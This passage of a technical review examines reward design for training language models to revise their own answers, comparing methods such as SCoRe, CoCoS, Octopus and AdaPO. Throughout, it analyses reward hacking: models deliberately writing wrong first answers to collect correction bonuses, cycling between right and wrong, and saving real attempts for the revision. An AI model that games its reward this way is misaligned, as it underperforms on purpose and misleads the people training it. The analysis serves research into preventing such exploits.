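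### Masking in two stages

Octopus follows that plan. Its model writes both answers in a single response, so an ordinary algorithm credits the whole episode by default, giving every token the same reward. That default led to the planted wrong letter described earlier.

In Stage I, Ding and colleagues keep the reward table from that failed run (1, 0.75, 0 and −0.25, plus a small reward for format) but mask the first answer. They also add a KL penalty that holds the first answer near its starting distribution. Masking is especially important here because their augmentation adds pairs that begin wrong and end right, and crediting the first answers in those pairs would teach the model to write wrong first answers.

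Under these conditions, the gap between first-answer and revised-answer accuracy widened gradually, without the earlier run's exploit. The comparison supports masking, although the KL penalty and the augmentation also changed between the runs. By the baseline argument, the term −0.25 × r1 should now have little effect on what the model learns, but the argument holds only approximately because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation and the augmentation selects pairs by their marks.

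Stage II removes the KL penalty and trains the first answer too, but only in pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. Ding and colleagues reason that when the first answer is wrong and the revision is right, the pair earns a high reward, so crediting the first answer would reinforce a mistake. The rule prevents this, but it does not guarantee that right first answers become more likely. That depends on which reward Stage II uses.

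The paper says Stage II changes the mask and the KL penalty but gives no new reward, so the Stage I reward table presumably still applies. If so, a pair earns 0.75 when both answers are right and 1 when a wrong first answer is followed by a right one. If a group of 16 has 4 pairs of the first kind and 12 of the second, the average reward is 0.94. Each pair with two right answers then has an advantage of −1.7 after division by the standard deviation. Because both answers are right, the mask applies this negative advantage to the first answer too. The update therefore makes the 4 right first answers less likely but does not act on the 12 wrong ones.

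The way Octopus builds its groups limits the problem. Whenever the eight original pairs include both right and wrong revised answers, the trainer fills the group so that it has eight of each. The average reward then cannot exceed 0.5, and a pair that was right twice always has a positive advantage. The problem can arise only when all eight original revised answers are right. In that case the trainer fills the group at random, on the grounds that "the advantage vanishes". That is true if the reward depends only on the revised answer, but with the Stage I table it is true only if the first answers are also all right or all wrong. Either Ding and colleagues overlooked this case or Stage II rewards only the final answer, and it is unclear from the paper which.

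The mask would weaken the exploit considerably even with the old table. Suppose a model repairs every wrong first answer and spoils none, and a share p of its first answers is right. Without division by the standard deviation, full credit favours wrong first answers by 0.25, the difference between the payments for repairing a wrong answer and keeping a right one. Selective masking reduces this advantage to 0.25 × (1 − p), so only a tenth of it remains at p = 0.9. A designer can remove the rest by paying 1 for both outcomes once the first answer is included in the update again. If the baseline argument holds, this change does not harm the revised answer.

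The full method averaged 71.7 over seven benchmarks. Without Stage I, the average fell 1.9 points to 69.8, below the 70.7 of GSPO, an ordinary single-answer algorithm with the same number of samples. Learning to correct first, with the first answer masked, therefore seems to help. Removing the augmentation lowered the average by 4.3 points, so most of the benefit came from giving the model enough corrections to learn from. Ding and colleagues did not report flip rates for either ablation or run Stage II with every first answer credited, so the value of the selective rule is unknown.

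### Rewarding only the reflection

A third possibility is to credit the reflection between the two answers, and neither answer itself. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a short reflection after a failed attempt and then try again. If the second try succeeds, GRPO rewards only the reflection tokens. The trainer sets the advantage of all other tokens to zero, including those of the successful answer, because the aim is to teach the model to reflect in general rather than to do one particular task.

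The first attempts are failures that the researchers collected before training, by sampling up to 64 responses per question and keeping the questions on which the model had failed. The model being trained therefore can't plant an error in the first answer, because that answer already exists and earns no reward. The researchers say they used collected failures for efficiency, but doing so also prevents this exploit.

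They tested the method on function calling (choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs) and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table averages their results over the four models trained on the first task and the six trained on the second:

| Task | First try, before | First try, after | Gain from second try, before | Gain from second try, after |
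|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 52.9% | 60.6% | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Countdown | 14.6% | 26.9% | 4.8 points | 8.6 points |

First answers improved more than the gain from reflecting did, even though the reward was credited to neither answer. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to write better reflections improves the model's reasoning in general. A model evidently doesn't need to be trained on its first answers to improve them, although results for the small models in Turn-RL show that indirect improvement can fall well short.

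The task is easier than intrinsic self-correction in one important respect, because the model reflects only after a verifier has marked its answer wrong, and the prompt includes that verdict. The model never has to decide whether to keep an answer, and it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. A designer could use reflection-only credit for a model deployed without a verifier, but the training would then have to include right first answers, and the reward would have to favor keeping them.

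### What the first answer loses under separate credit

Per-answer credit also fails to reward a first answer for helping the model reach the right result later, for instance by setting out its working clearly enough to check. When the first answer receives only r1, a nearly correct attempt gets the same reward as a blank one.

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, work out how much credit an early attempt should receive if the aim is for the model to succeed eventually. In their setting, the model finds out after each attempt whether it passed, and stops once it succeeds. With two attempts, a correct first attempt gets a credit of 1, and a wrong one should get a credit equal to the probability that the second attempt succeeds. If that probability is 30%, a correct first attempt should get 0.7 more credit than a wrong one. Rewarding each attempt only for its own result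 makes the difference 1, which puts too much weight on the first attempt. Their method multiplies the first attempt's advantage by an estimate of the failure rate of later attempts, which is 0.7 in this example.

Whole-episode credit gives the correct difference on average, but it is noisier because a wrong attempt receives either 1 or 0 depending on what happens next. Ildiz and colleagues prove that using the exact chance of later success instead never increases the variance of the update for an attempt, and reduces it unless later success is certain or impossible.

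Their analysis also clarifies when reinforcing a wrong first answer that the model later repaired is a problem. If the reward counts only eventual success, that reinforcement is noise, because right first answers still receive more reward on average as long as the model tends to keep them. If the reward gives more for a repair than for being right twice, the reinforcement systematically pushes the model in the wrong direction, and sampling more pairs will not fix this.

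On MATH with two attempts, the adjusted weights gave the highest rate of eventual success, mostly through better second attempts. Rewarding each attempt for its own score came second and needed the fewest attempts, because it put more emphasis on getting the first one right. Whole-episode credit came last. Rewarding each attempt separately, though supposedly biased, may be the better choice for a product where users read the first answer or each extra attempt is expensive.

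## Protecting the first answer by payment, anchoring and adaptive rewards

Separate credit is not always an option. A model that writes both answers in a single response usually gets one reward for the whole response, and the very small models in Turn-RL ended up worse when the trainer left their first programs alone. If the first answer shares in the reward for a correction, the designer has to protect it another way. Designers have tried rewarding a correct first answer, anchoring first answers to a reference model, adjusting the reward to the model's error rate, and supplying errors for the model to correct instead of relying on its own.

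### Paying for a right first answer

The direct remedy is to add a term w × r1 to the reward and raise w until right-to-right scores at least as high as wrong-to-right. This requires a w of 0.5 for the CoCoS reward, 0.25 for the SRPO table as Ding and colleagues give it, and 9 for SCoRe's summed reward. But with these values the three rewards become r2, r2 and 11 × r2, and rewarding only r2 often ends in non-correcting collapse. The added term removes the flip bonus along with the exploit, so something else has to encourage revision.

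In Self-Disagreement it comes from the opposing argument. Abbasloo and Cheng pay 1 for a right first answer, which brings the payment for keeping it to 2. A correction earns 1 if the challenge was right, and double that if the challenge was wrong too. A correction can equal a kept answer but never beat it. (The separate 0.4 for a right verdict is available in all three cases.)

On average, a model earns less by planting an error in its first answer and correcting it than by keeping a right answer. Over 256,000 training exchanges, the opposing turn reached the right answer in 38% of cases where the first answer was wrong. At that rate, a model that repaired every planted error would earn 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 2 = 1.62, compared with 2 for keeping a right answer. The real loss would probably be larger because the same model writes the challenge, so on a question it can solve, the challenge will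 often be right and the correction will earn only 1.

This reward did little or no harm to first answers. They averaged 55.6% over nine benchmarks on Qwen3-8B and 36.9% on Gemma-2 9B, compared with 54.1% and 37.0% after training on single answers. The KL penalty can't explain this, because its weight was only 0.001.

Still, it is unclear whether the reward for a right first answer kept the model from planting errors to correct later. Abbasloo and Cheng also tried a return that halved this reward and added 0.3 for a self-made correction. Under that return, keeping a right answer earns 1.5 and a self-made correction earns 2.3, so a model that repaired every planted error would average about 1.8 and come out ahead. Yet first-answer accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 71.0% under the standard return, a difference of one question in 327. Each figure comes from a single run, measured after 150 steps.

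The most likely reason is that training had almost no successful self-corrections to reinforce. When its first answer and the challenge were both wrong, untrained Qwen's final answer was right 3.5% of the time. Training with the doubled reward raised this only to 4.3%, and on Gemma the rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, perhaps because the questions left in that group were harder. Self-Disagreement teaches a model to judge an argument but does little to teach it to find its own mistakes, the skill a flip bonus is meant to encourage.

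### Payment for keeping and payment for starting right

In the fixed-reward experiment in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, revision hardly improved the answers when right-to-right earned a higher reward than wrong-to-right. This result may not count against every such reward, because a designer can give right-to-right the highest reward in two ways, which affect revision differently.

Suppose the starting reward is r2, which gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. Adding 0.5 × r1 changes these to 1, 1.5, 0 and 0.5. The extra 0.5 depends only on the first answer, so the penalty ratio stays at 1 and the model should revise as readily as before. Raising only the right-to-right reward instead gives 1, 1.5, 0 and 0. The model then loses 1.5 by making a right answer wrong and gains 1 by correcting a wrong one. The careful reviser from the section on penalties should therefore leave an answer alone once it is 67%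 sure of it, instead of 75%.

The paper doesn't give the four rewards used in the fixed-reward runs. In its own method, the basic rewards for right-to-wrong and wrong-to-wrong are equal. If the fixed rewards shared that feature, they were of the kind that discourages revision. Bao and colleagues' model did learn to revise under a reward table that adds a plain r1, so including r1 is the better choice. The drawback is that, under whole-episode credit, a wrong-to-right pair scores below a right-to-right pair, so on easy questions the update may not reinforce the correction at all.

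### SCoRe's first stage

An anchor works on the model instead of the reward table. In the first of SCoRe's two stages, Kumar and colleagues reward only the revised answer and penalize any change in the distribution of first answers. The trainer maximizes

average of r2 − β × KL(new model's first answers ‖ base model's first answers)

with β = 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming. The light general penalty that applies to both answers throughout training has a weight of 0.01.

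The anchor was meant to prevent collapse, not to stop the model from deliberately worsening its first answer. Without an anchor, training tends to improve both answers together. When the first answer is held in place, the model can raise its reward only by writing a revised answer that differs from it. Kumar and colleagues concede that this looks wasteful, because a better first answer should lead to a better revised one. They accept the inefficiency for one stage, then drop the strict anchor and train both answers.

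Without the first stage, the gain from revision on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2. First-answer accuracy was nearly the same (59.2% without the stage and 60.0% with it), but revised-answer accuracy was 3 points higher for the model trained with both stages, a difference of 15 problems out of 500.

This ablation removes the entire stage, so it doesn't isolate the anchor. The run described in the first section is a closer comparison because it had nearly the same objective without the strict anchor. In that run, the trainer rewarded only the revised answer, and the gap between the two answers failed to widen. During SCoRe's first stage the gap did widen, and the model kept proposing different answers on its second attempt. Both results appear only as training curves, but they suggest the anchor itself matters.

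### How much an anchor can hold

How far an anchor can restrain sabotage follows from a standard result about KL penalties. When a trainer maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, the best possible distribution is

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(reward ÷ β)

If a wrong first answer leads to a higher reward than a right one by a fixed gap, the odds of a wrong first answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(gap ÷ β).

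If a reference model is right 60% of the time, its odds of a wrong first answer are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Suppose a planted error earns 0.25 more than a right answer, the difference between the wrong-to-right and right-to-right rewards in the SRPO table that Ding and colleagues used. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.25/0.1) = 12.2, which raises the odds to 8.1 and the share of wrong first answers from 40% to 89%. At β = 1, the multiplier is only 1.28, and the share rises to 46%.

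A strong anchor also limits improvement. The last column below shows the share of wrong first answers when the reward is honest and a right first answer earns 1 more than a wrong one.

| KL weight β | Wrong first answers if a planted error earns 0.25 more | Wrong first answers if a right one earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 89% | almost 0% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 1% |
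| 1 | 46% | 20% |

An anchor strong enough to limit the effect of a small flip bonus would therefore also preserve many of the model's ordinary errors. It would not protect against a large bonus. If SCoRe's first answers had received the summed reward, the gap would have been 9, and even at β = 1 the odds of a wrong answer would have multiplied by about 8,000.

These figures apply to training that reaches the optimum, but real runs stop earlier. They also depend on how the 60% is spread over questions. If the reference model is right 99% of the time on a question, wrong answers can rise from 1% to only 11% at β = 0.1, so an anchor protects best on questions the reference model already answered reliably.

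Two implementation details can weaken an anchor even if β stays the same. Some trainers average the penalty over an answer's tokens instead of summing it, which makes the penalty for a 500-token answer 500 times smaller than the formula assumes. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which widens the gap between rewards to at least 2 when the group has only two different ones. If the KL penalty isn't divided too, a gap of 2 at β = 1 raises the share of wrong first answers to 83% instead of 46%.

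### When the anchor made training collapse

Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B before they designed CoCoS. The KL penalty on the first program grew out of control, the reward fell to zero and training collapsed. Training also collapsed with another small model. It was stable when the KL penalty on the first program was switched off.

They blame the model's tendency to copy its first program. When the revised program was wrong, Qwen had changed almost nothing in 93% of cases (an edit distance of at most 0.05, as a share of the programs' length), compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two programs are nearly identical, a penalty anchoring the first to the reference model also restrains the second, counteracting the reward that moves the revised program away from that model.

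To test this explanation, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on pairs in which the first program came from Qwen and the second from Gemini, so that it learned to write two different programs. This version trained stably even with an anchor of 0.25.

The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They had deliberately overfitted the fine-tuned model to MBPP, the training set, so it could also earn rewards much more easily from the start. The KL penalty also exploded, which suggests that the updates themselves had become unstable. If the anchor had merely held both programs in place, the model should have stayed close to its reference and the penalty should have stayed small. Model size may matter too, since Abbasloo and Cheng used SCoRe's first stage with an anchor of 0.1 on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and both models finished training.

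A designer can easily check for this problem by measuring how often the untrained model changes its answer when told to revise. If it almost never does, it probably needs examples of real revisions before an anchor can separate the two answers. CoCoS avoids the problem by dropping the strict anchor. Its reward subtracts half of the first program's score instead of all of it, which weakens the incentive to write a bad first program but doesn't remove it.

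### A reward that follows the error rate

A fixed reward treats every question alike, whether the model nearly always gets it right or nearly always fails. AdaPO, the method in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, sets the payments separately for each question. It samples several pairs and measures P, the share of first answers that are wrong. Every pair starts with a base payment of 1 if the revised answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the trainer adds an adjustment:

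- Revised answer right: K × (P − 0.6), where K is positive after a wrong first answer and negative after a right one.
- Revised answer wrong: K × P, where K is negative after a wrong first answer and positive after a right one.

Wang and colleagues found the threshold of 0.6 by grid search. Above it, the reward for correcting a wrong answer is larger than the reward for keeping a right one, and the reverse is true below it. On hard questions, the second adjustment reduces the penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid right first answers in order to escape the penalty.

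The paper's worked example, in which half of the first answers are wrong, fits K values of 1 and −1 for the first adjustment and −0.5 and 0.5 for the second. The table applies those values to other error rates. The last column gives the repair rate above which planting an error increases the reward, for a model that keeps all its right answers.

| Share of first answers wrong | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-right | Wrong-to-wrong | Right-to-wrong | Planting pays above |
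|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.65 | 1.35 | −1.13 | −0.88 | never |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.10 | −1.25 | −0.75 | never |
| 75% | 1.15 | 0.85 | −1.38 | −0.63 | 0.88 |
| 87.5% | 1.28 | 0.73 | −1.44 | −0.56 | 0.80 |

The penalty ratio also changes, from about 1.25 in the first row to 0.47 in the last, so the model has more reason to keep its answers on questions it usually gets right and to change them on questions it usually gets wrong. This is sensible if the model can tell the two kinds apart without a verifier.

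AdaPO's KL weights also vary. Each answer has its own anchor:

β1 = λ × max(wrong-to-right − right-to-right, 0) + β_base

β2 = λ × max(right-to-right − wrong-to-right, 0) + β_base

The anchor on the first answer tightens when correcting an answer earns more reward than keeping it, to stop the model from learning to make errors that it can then correct. When keeping the answer earns more, the anchor on the revised answer tightens instead, to keep the model from simply repeating its first answer.

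### Whether sabotage can raise its own pay

The rule treats questions with high error rates as hard, but deliberate errors raise the error rate just as genuine ones do. On any question above the threshold, each deliberate error therefore increases the reward for correcting the next one and reduces the reward for being right from the start, whereas a fixed flip bonus at least stays the same size.

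The loop is hard to start. On a question that the model answers correctly seven times out of eight, correcting a wrong first answer receives a reward of 0.53, while keeping a right one receives 1.48. The update therefore pushes the model towards a right first answer, whereas a fixed flip bonus would reward the initial mistake. Questions the model has mastered are the safest under this reward, although they are the most dangerous under a fixed bonus.

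The protection is weakest on questions that the model usually gets wrong even when it tries. It cannot reliably repair a planted error on these questions, but it can write a throwaway first answer and save its real attempt for the revision. Suppose that a real attempt succeeds a quarter of the time and that the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one. When 75% of first answers are wrong, saving the attempt earns more reward only if the model repairs fewer than about 4% of its errors from real attempts. As throwaway answers push the error rate towards 100%, this limit rises to about 9%, so the exploit becomes easier to sustain once the model has adopted it. Many models start training with repair rates this low.

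The anchor has to break the loop. In the worst case, where the model repairs every planted error, the gain from planting is the wrong-to-right reward minus the right-to-right reward. β1 grows in proportion to the same difference, so the gain divided by β1 cannot exceed 1 ÷ λ, however high the error rate climbs. The protection depends almost entirely on a suitable λ because, by the KL formula, the odds of a wrong first answer can grow by a factor of up to exp(1 ÷ λ), which is 1.1 if λ is 10, 2.7 if λ is 1, and about 22,000 if λ is 0.1.

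Dividing by the standard deviation, which AdaPO inherits from GRPO, undermines this bound. If five of eight pairs begin wrong and all eight end right, the first-answer error rate is 62.5%, just above the threshold, and the rewards for correcting a wrong answer and keeping a right one differ by only 0.05. The anchor tightens by only 0.05 × λ, but the division stretches the difference in reward to about 2.1, giving each corrected pair an advantage of +0.77 and each pair that was right twice −1.29. One more right first answer would reverse the signs. A reward designed to change smoothly can therefore produce abrupt changes in the advantages, and just above the threshold only the fixed minimum, β_base, offers much resistance.

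### AdaPO's results

No runaway loop appeared in the published experiments. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with AdaPO and with ordinary GRPO on the same data, then tested both on eight benchmarks of questions about images:

| Benchmark | Untrained, first answer | GRPO, first answer | AdaPO, first answer | AdaPO, revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.2% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
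| MathVerse | 48.6% | 52.3% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| MathVision | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.9% | 29.6% |
| WeMath | 62.1% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| MMStar | 63.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| AI2D | 83.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.9% | 37.6% | 38.8% | 40.2% |
| MMMU | 54.3% | 54.3% | 54.4% | 56.8% |
| Average | 55.4% | 57.0% | 57.6% | 60.2% |

AdaPO's first answers were slightly better than GRPO's on all eight benchmarks. They were worse than the untrained model's only on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. GRPO's fell further there, so sabotage is unlikely to have caused the drop. Revision raised AdaPO's average score by 2.6 points but lowered GRPO's from 57.0% to 55.8%. AdaPO also did best on two older models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B. This is good evidence that a model can learn to revise under a reward that sometimes favors correcting a wrong first answer over keeping a right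 one, without giving worse first answers than it would after ordinary training.

The ablations give a less tidy picture of what protected them:

| Version | First answer | Revised answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdaPO | 57.6% | 60.2% | 2.6 |
| Without the changing KL weights | 56.2% | 58.6% | 2.4 |
| Without data filtering | 54.3% | 57.5% | 3.2 |

Removing the changing KL weights lowered first-answer accuracy by 1.4 points, as expected if the weights restrain planted errors. But the first answers were still better than the untrained model's. The adaptive rewards, which favor correct first answers on every question with an error rate below 60%, may be the main reason they did not collapse.

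Data filtering, which selects questions before and during training, made a bigger difference. Without it, first-answer accuracy fell below the untrained model's, and the gain from revision was slightly larger. If the filter removes questions that the model nearly always fails, it also removes those where AdaPO most rewards a wrong first answer. That would explain the pattern, but ordinary harm from training on unsuitable questions would produce much the same results.

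### Supplying errors for the model to correct

A flip bonus gives the model an incentive to make errors, partly because training would otherwise run short of them. The designer can instead supply errors most simply by choosing questions that the model often gets wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng left out questions that the untrained model answered correctly more than 60% of the time, so that "correction is the common event". They made this selection only once, so the supply of errors shrinks as the model improves.

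Another way is to take first answers from a model that is no longer being trained. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues sampled the base model repeatedly and gave its solutions as first answers to the model under training, which only had to write the revised answers. The model under training can't introduce errors into first answers it didn't write, and the supplied answers still contain errors even as its own answers improve. Kumar and colleagues report substantial benefits, mainly in the second stage and when training data are limited, but give no figures.

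A model that learns to correct mistakes in answers supplied by another model may not learn to correct its own. Kumar and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned models on pairs of wrong and right solutions sampled from the base model. As training went on, the models became better at correcting a fixed set of the base model's first answers, even on new problems, but worse at correcting their own.

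The programming results show that a test on supplied errors can be misleading. MBPP-R is a set of wrong programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. The fine-tuned model repaired 59.8% of them and the SCoRe model 60.6%, compared with 47.3% for the base model. On HumanEval, each model revised its own programs, which lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 12.2. Reinforcement learning on supplied answers might transfer better than imitation did, but a designer should measure revision on the model's own first answers.

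Octopus keeps the errors closer to those the model currently makes by recombining its current samples. Ding and colleagues sample eight responses per question, split each into its first and revised answer, and combine every first answer with every revised one, giving 64 possible pairs. If three of the first answers are wrong and five of the revised answers are right, 15 of the 64 pairs go from wrong to right, even if none of the original responses corrected an error. The trainer keeps the eight original responses and adds eight recombined ones, preferring wrong-to-right pairs and aiming for equal numbers of right and wrong revised answers.

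Which pairs the trainer adds matters more than how many. Without re-pairing, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 71.7 to 67.4. Adding eight pairs chosen at random gave an average of 68.6, so the selection rule accounts for about 3 of the 4.3 points. Generating responses takes much of the training time, so re-pairing is also faster than generating more of them. A step with re-pairing took 958 seconds, compared with 1,323 for ordinary training with 16 fresh responses.

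The method requires each revised answer to be a complete solution that makes sense after any first answer, so Ding and colleagues first fine-tune the model on examples of the format. It also requires the trainer to mask the wrong first answers, because they are still the model's own text.

The model may also learn something narrower than self-correction from these pairs. The revised answer in a recombined pair wasn't written in response to the first answer that now precedes it, so it can't point to the mistake or build on the parts that were right. It shows the model solving the problem again from the beginning. Starting again is useful when the first answer is wrong, but these pairs give the model little practice in telling whether it is. Neither project relies on supplied errors alone. SCoRe mixes the base model's answers with the model's own, and Octopus keeps all eight original responses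 in every group of 16.

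## Paying for partial progress and for more than two attempts

The rewards described so far cover two answers, each marked right or wrong. Some designers allow more than two attempts, and some give partial credit, for example for the share of tests that a program passes. Both choices create new ways for the model to earn a progress bonus without real progress. Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem with simpler agents in the 1990s, and a theorem from that time shows which progress bonuses avoid it.

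### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point. It collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

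Klassen (2016) quotes this result in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and gives a simpler example. A row of positions leads to a goal worth 100 points, and each step loses 1 point. Suppose the trainer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. An agent with unlimited time earns more by repeating this forever than by collecting the 100. If the trainer also subtracts 3 for each step back, going forward and back loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

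Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds the following payment to each move:

discount × potential of new state − potential of old state

Adding these rewards does not change which policies are best. The paper also proves that any other form of change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the task.

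The theorem has a condition about how an episode ends, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains by adding up the payments. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Without a discount, they cancel and leave

total extra payment = potential of final state − potential of starting state

The starting potential is harmless because the agent can't change it. But the agent's actions determine where the episode ends, so the final potential can affect which actions it learns to take. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Adding the potentials brings the totals to 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to choose the first ending even though its original reward is lower. The potential therefore has to be 0 wherever an episode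 ends.

### Cycling between right and wrong

Suppose a model answers the same question four times. The trainer adds 1 to its reward whenever a wrong answer becomes right and subtracts 0.5 whenever a right answer becomes wrong. A model that goes wrong, right, right, right gets a total of 1. One that goes wrong, right, wrong, right gets 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so a model can increase its reward by changing a right answer to a wrong one and then correcting it.

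The table compares this reward with two alternatives:

| Four answers | Bonus 1, penalty 0.5 | Bonus 1, penalty 1 | Bonus 1, penalty 1, plus first mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, right, wrong, right | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, wrong, right, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When the bonus and penalty are equal, the payments are differences between successive marks, and they cancel as in Grześ's sum:

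(r2 − r1) + (r3 − r2) + (r4 − r3) = r4 − r1

Cycling no longer earns extra reward, but the model still gets 1 for starting wrong and ending right, and 0 for being right throughout. Adding the first answer's mark to the reward leaves only r4, the final answer's mark. This removes the reward for a wrong start, but also the extra incentive to revise.

The theorem explains why the exploit and the incentive disappear together. Let the potential be the mark on the latest answer, and 0 before the model has answered. Writing the first answer is itself an action, so the first reward should be r1 − 0. A bonus that starts with r2 − r1 omits this reward and treats r1 as a fixed starting potential, although the model's own answer determined it.

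The potential has to return to 0 at the end, so the last shaping reward is −r4. The shaping rewards then add up to zero for every possible series of answers, leaving only the ordinary reward for a right final answer. That reward is the same whether a model is right throughout or corrects its answer at the last moment. Any bonus that favors the late correction changes which policy is best, and the new best policy starts with a wrong answer whenever the model can reliably correct it.

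Safe progress rewards can still be useful, because the theorem only covers which policy is best, and non-correcting collapse depends on which policy training finds. Rewards that add up to zero have no effect under whole-episode credit, but they can help under per-answer credit because the training signal reflects more clearly what each answer contributed.

SCoRe's subtraction of 10 × r1 is an example of potential-based shaping, and it reduces noise without changing the average update. Because SCoRe uses a discount of 0, the theorem's shaping term is minus the potential of the old state, and here that potential is 10 × r1.

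### CoCoS with a third answer

Cho and colleagues wrote the CoCoS reward for any number of answers, although they trained with only two. For three answers it is

γ² × r1 + γ × (r2 − r1) + (r3 − r2)

and at their setting of γ = 0.5 this becomes

r3 − 0.5 × r2 − 0.25 × r1

The latest change counts in full and the one before it counts half as much, so the changes no longer cancel. These are the payments when the last answer is right (when it is wrong, each is lower by 1):

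| First two answers | Payment |
|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.25 |
| Wrong, right | 0.50 |
| Right, wrong | 0.75 |
| Wrong, wrong | 1.00 |

Three right answers earn the least, 0.25, and two wrong answers followed by a right one earn the most, 1. The reward also encourages cycling, since a model that spoils a right answer and then repairs it earns 0.75. Each additional answer halves the reward for being right throughout, to 0.125 with four answers, while a model that is right only on its last answer still earns 1.

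A third answer could be enough to reward sabotage by the Qwen model that Cho and colleagues trained. The model repaired 20% of wrong programs and kept 96% of right ones. If those rates also held for a third program, a wrong first program would earn 0.25 on average with right-or-wrong marks, and a right one 0.20.

Raising γ only partly helps. At γ = 0.71, three right answers receive a reward of 0.5, the same as two right answers in the published version. But the sequence right, wrong, right still receives 0.79.

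All of this follows from the formula, and no experiment has tested it. Cho and colleagues stopped at two answers because of the resources training requires, and suggest that training with more might bring further gains. A designer who follows that suggestion should change the reward first. Training on longer series may be unnecessary, because when Cho and colleagues let the trained Qwen model keep revising its MBPP programs, accuracy kept rising. The share of programs that went from right to wrong stayed small and shrank with each round.

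### Paying for the share of tests passed

The main version of CoCoS replaces each right-or-wrong mark with the share of tests that the program passes. If a program passes one test out of three and its revision passes two, the pair earns 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.50. With right-or-wrong marks, the pair would earn nothing because both programs are wrong. A revision that reduces the number of passing tests from two to one earns 0, compared with 0.33 for leaving the program unchanged.

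Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each kind of mark. They tested both versions on MBPP, HumanEval and ODEX, a set of Python tasks that draws on many libraries. The last two columns count individual tests instead of whole programs:

| Test set | Marks in training | First program right | Revised program right | Tests fixed | Tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Right or wrong | 45.0% | 51.2% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
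| MBPP | Share of tests | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| HumanEval | Right or wrong | 24.4% | 27.4% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| HumanEval | Share of tests | 29.3% | 32.3% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| ODEX | Right or wrong | 23.0% | 25.7% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| ODEX | Share of tests | 23.0% | 28.9% | 34.2% | 0.0% |

Rewarding the share of tests passed gave better revised programs and fewer broken tests on all three sets. But on HumanEval, revision added 3.0 points under both rewards, so the whole advantage of eight problems out of 164 came from better first programs. The ODEX figures for individual tests are hard to trust. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the proportion of previously passed tests that failed after revision is around 40% in the paper's text but 3.9% in its table.

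Graded marks also reduce the reward for planting a small error. Under right-or-wrong marks, a first program that fails one test out of three counts as wrong, so repairing it earns 1. With graded marks, the same pair earns 0.67, much closer to the 0.50 for passing every test both times. An error that makes the program fail every test still earns as much as before, and it can be just as easy to undo as a small one, like the misnamed function in Cho and colleagues' example.

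Partial marks can also reward a program that has made no progress. In the same example, two of the three tests expect the answer True, so a function that always returns True would score 0.67 without checking for duplicates.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, had a similar problem when they trained a model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. When they rewarded kernels just for compiling or running, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

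The bonus should be proportional to the improvement, especially with several attempts. If each bonus is the increase in the fraction of tests passed, the bonuses for a program that goes from passing no tests to passing all three add up to 1, whether that takes one revision or three. A flat bonus for any improvement, like the 0.1 that led the chart-to-code model to write very poor first programs, would total three times as much if the model fixed one test per revision instead of all three at once.

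### Paying for a better chance of success

A mathematical solution has no tests to pass along the way. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) measure the progress made by each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. To estimate that chance, they have a model called the prover complete the solution many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds. They then train a second model to predict these estimates, so they don't have to sample new completions for every step.

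The result depends on which model serves as the prover. Setlur and colleagues show that when the model in training is its own prover, its progress estimates produce the same update as rewarding the final answer alone. A standard policy-gradient algorithm already compares the chance of success after each step with the average chance before it, so the bonus adds no information.

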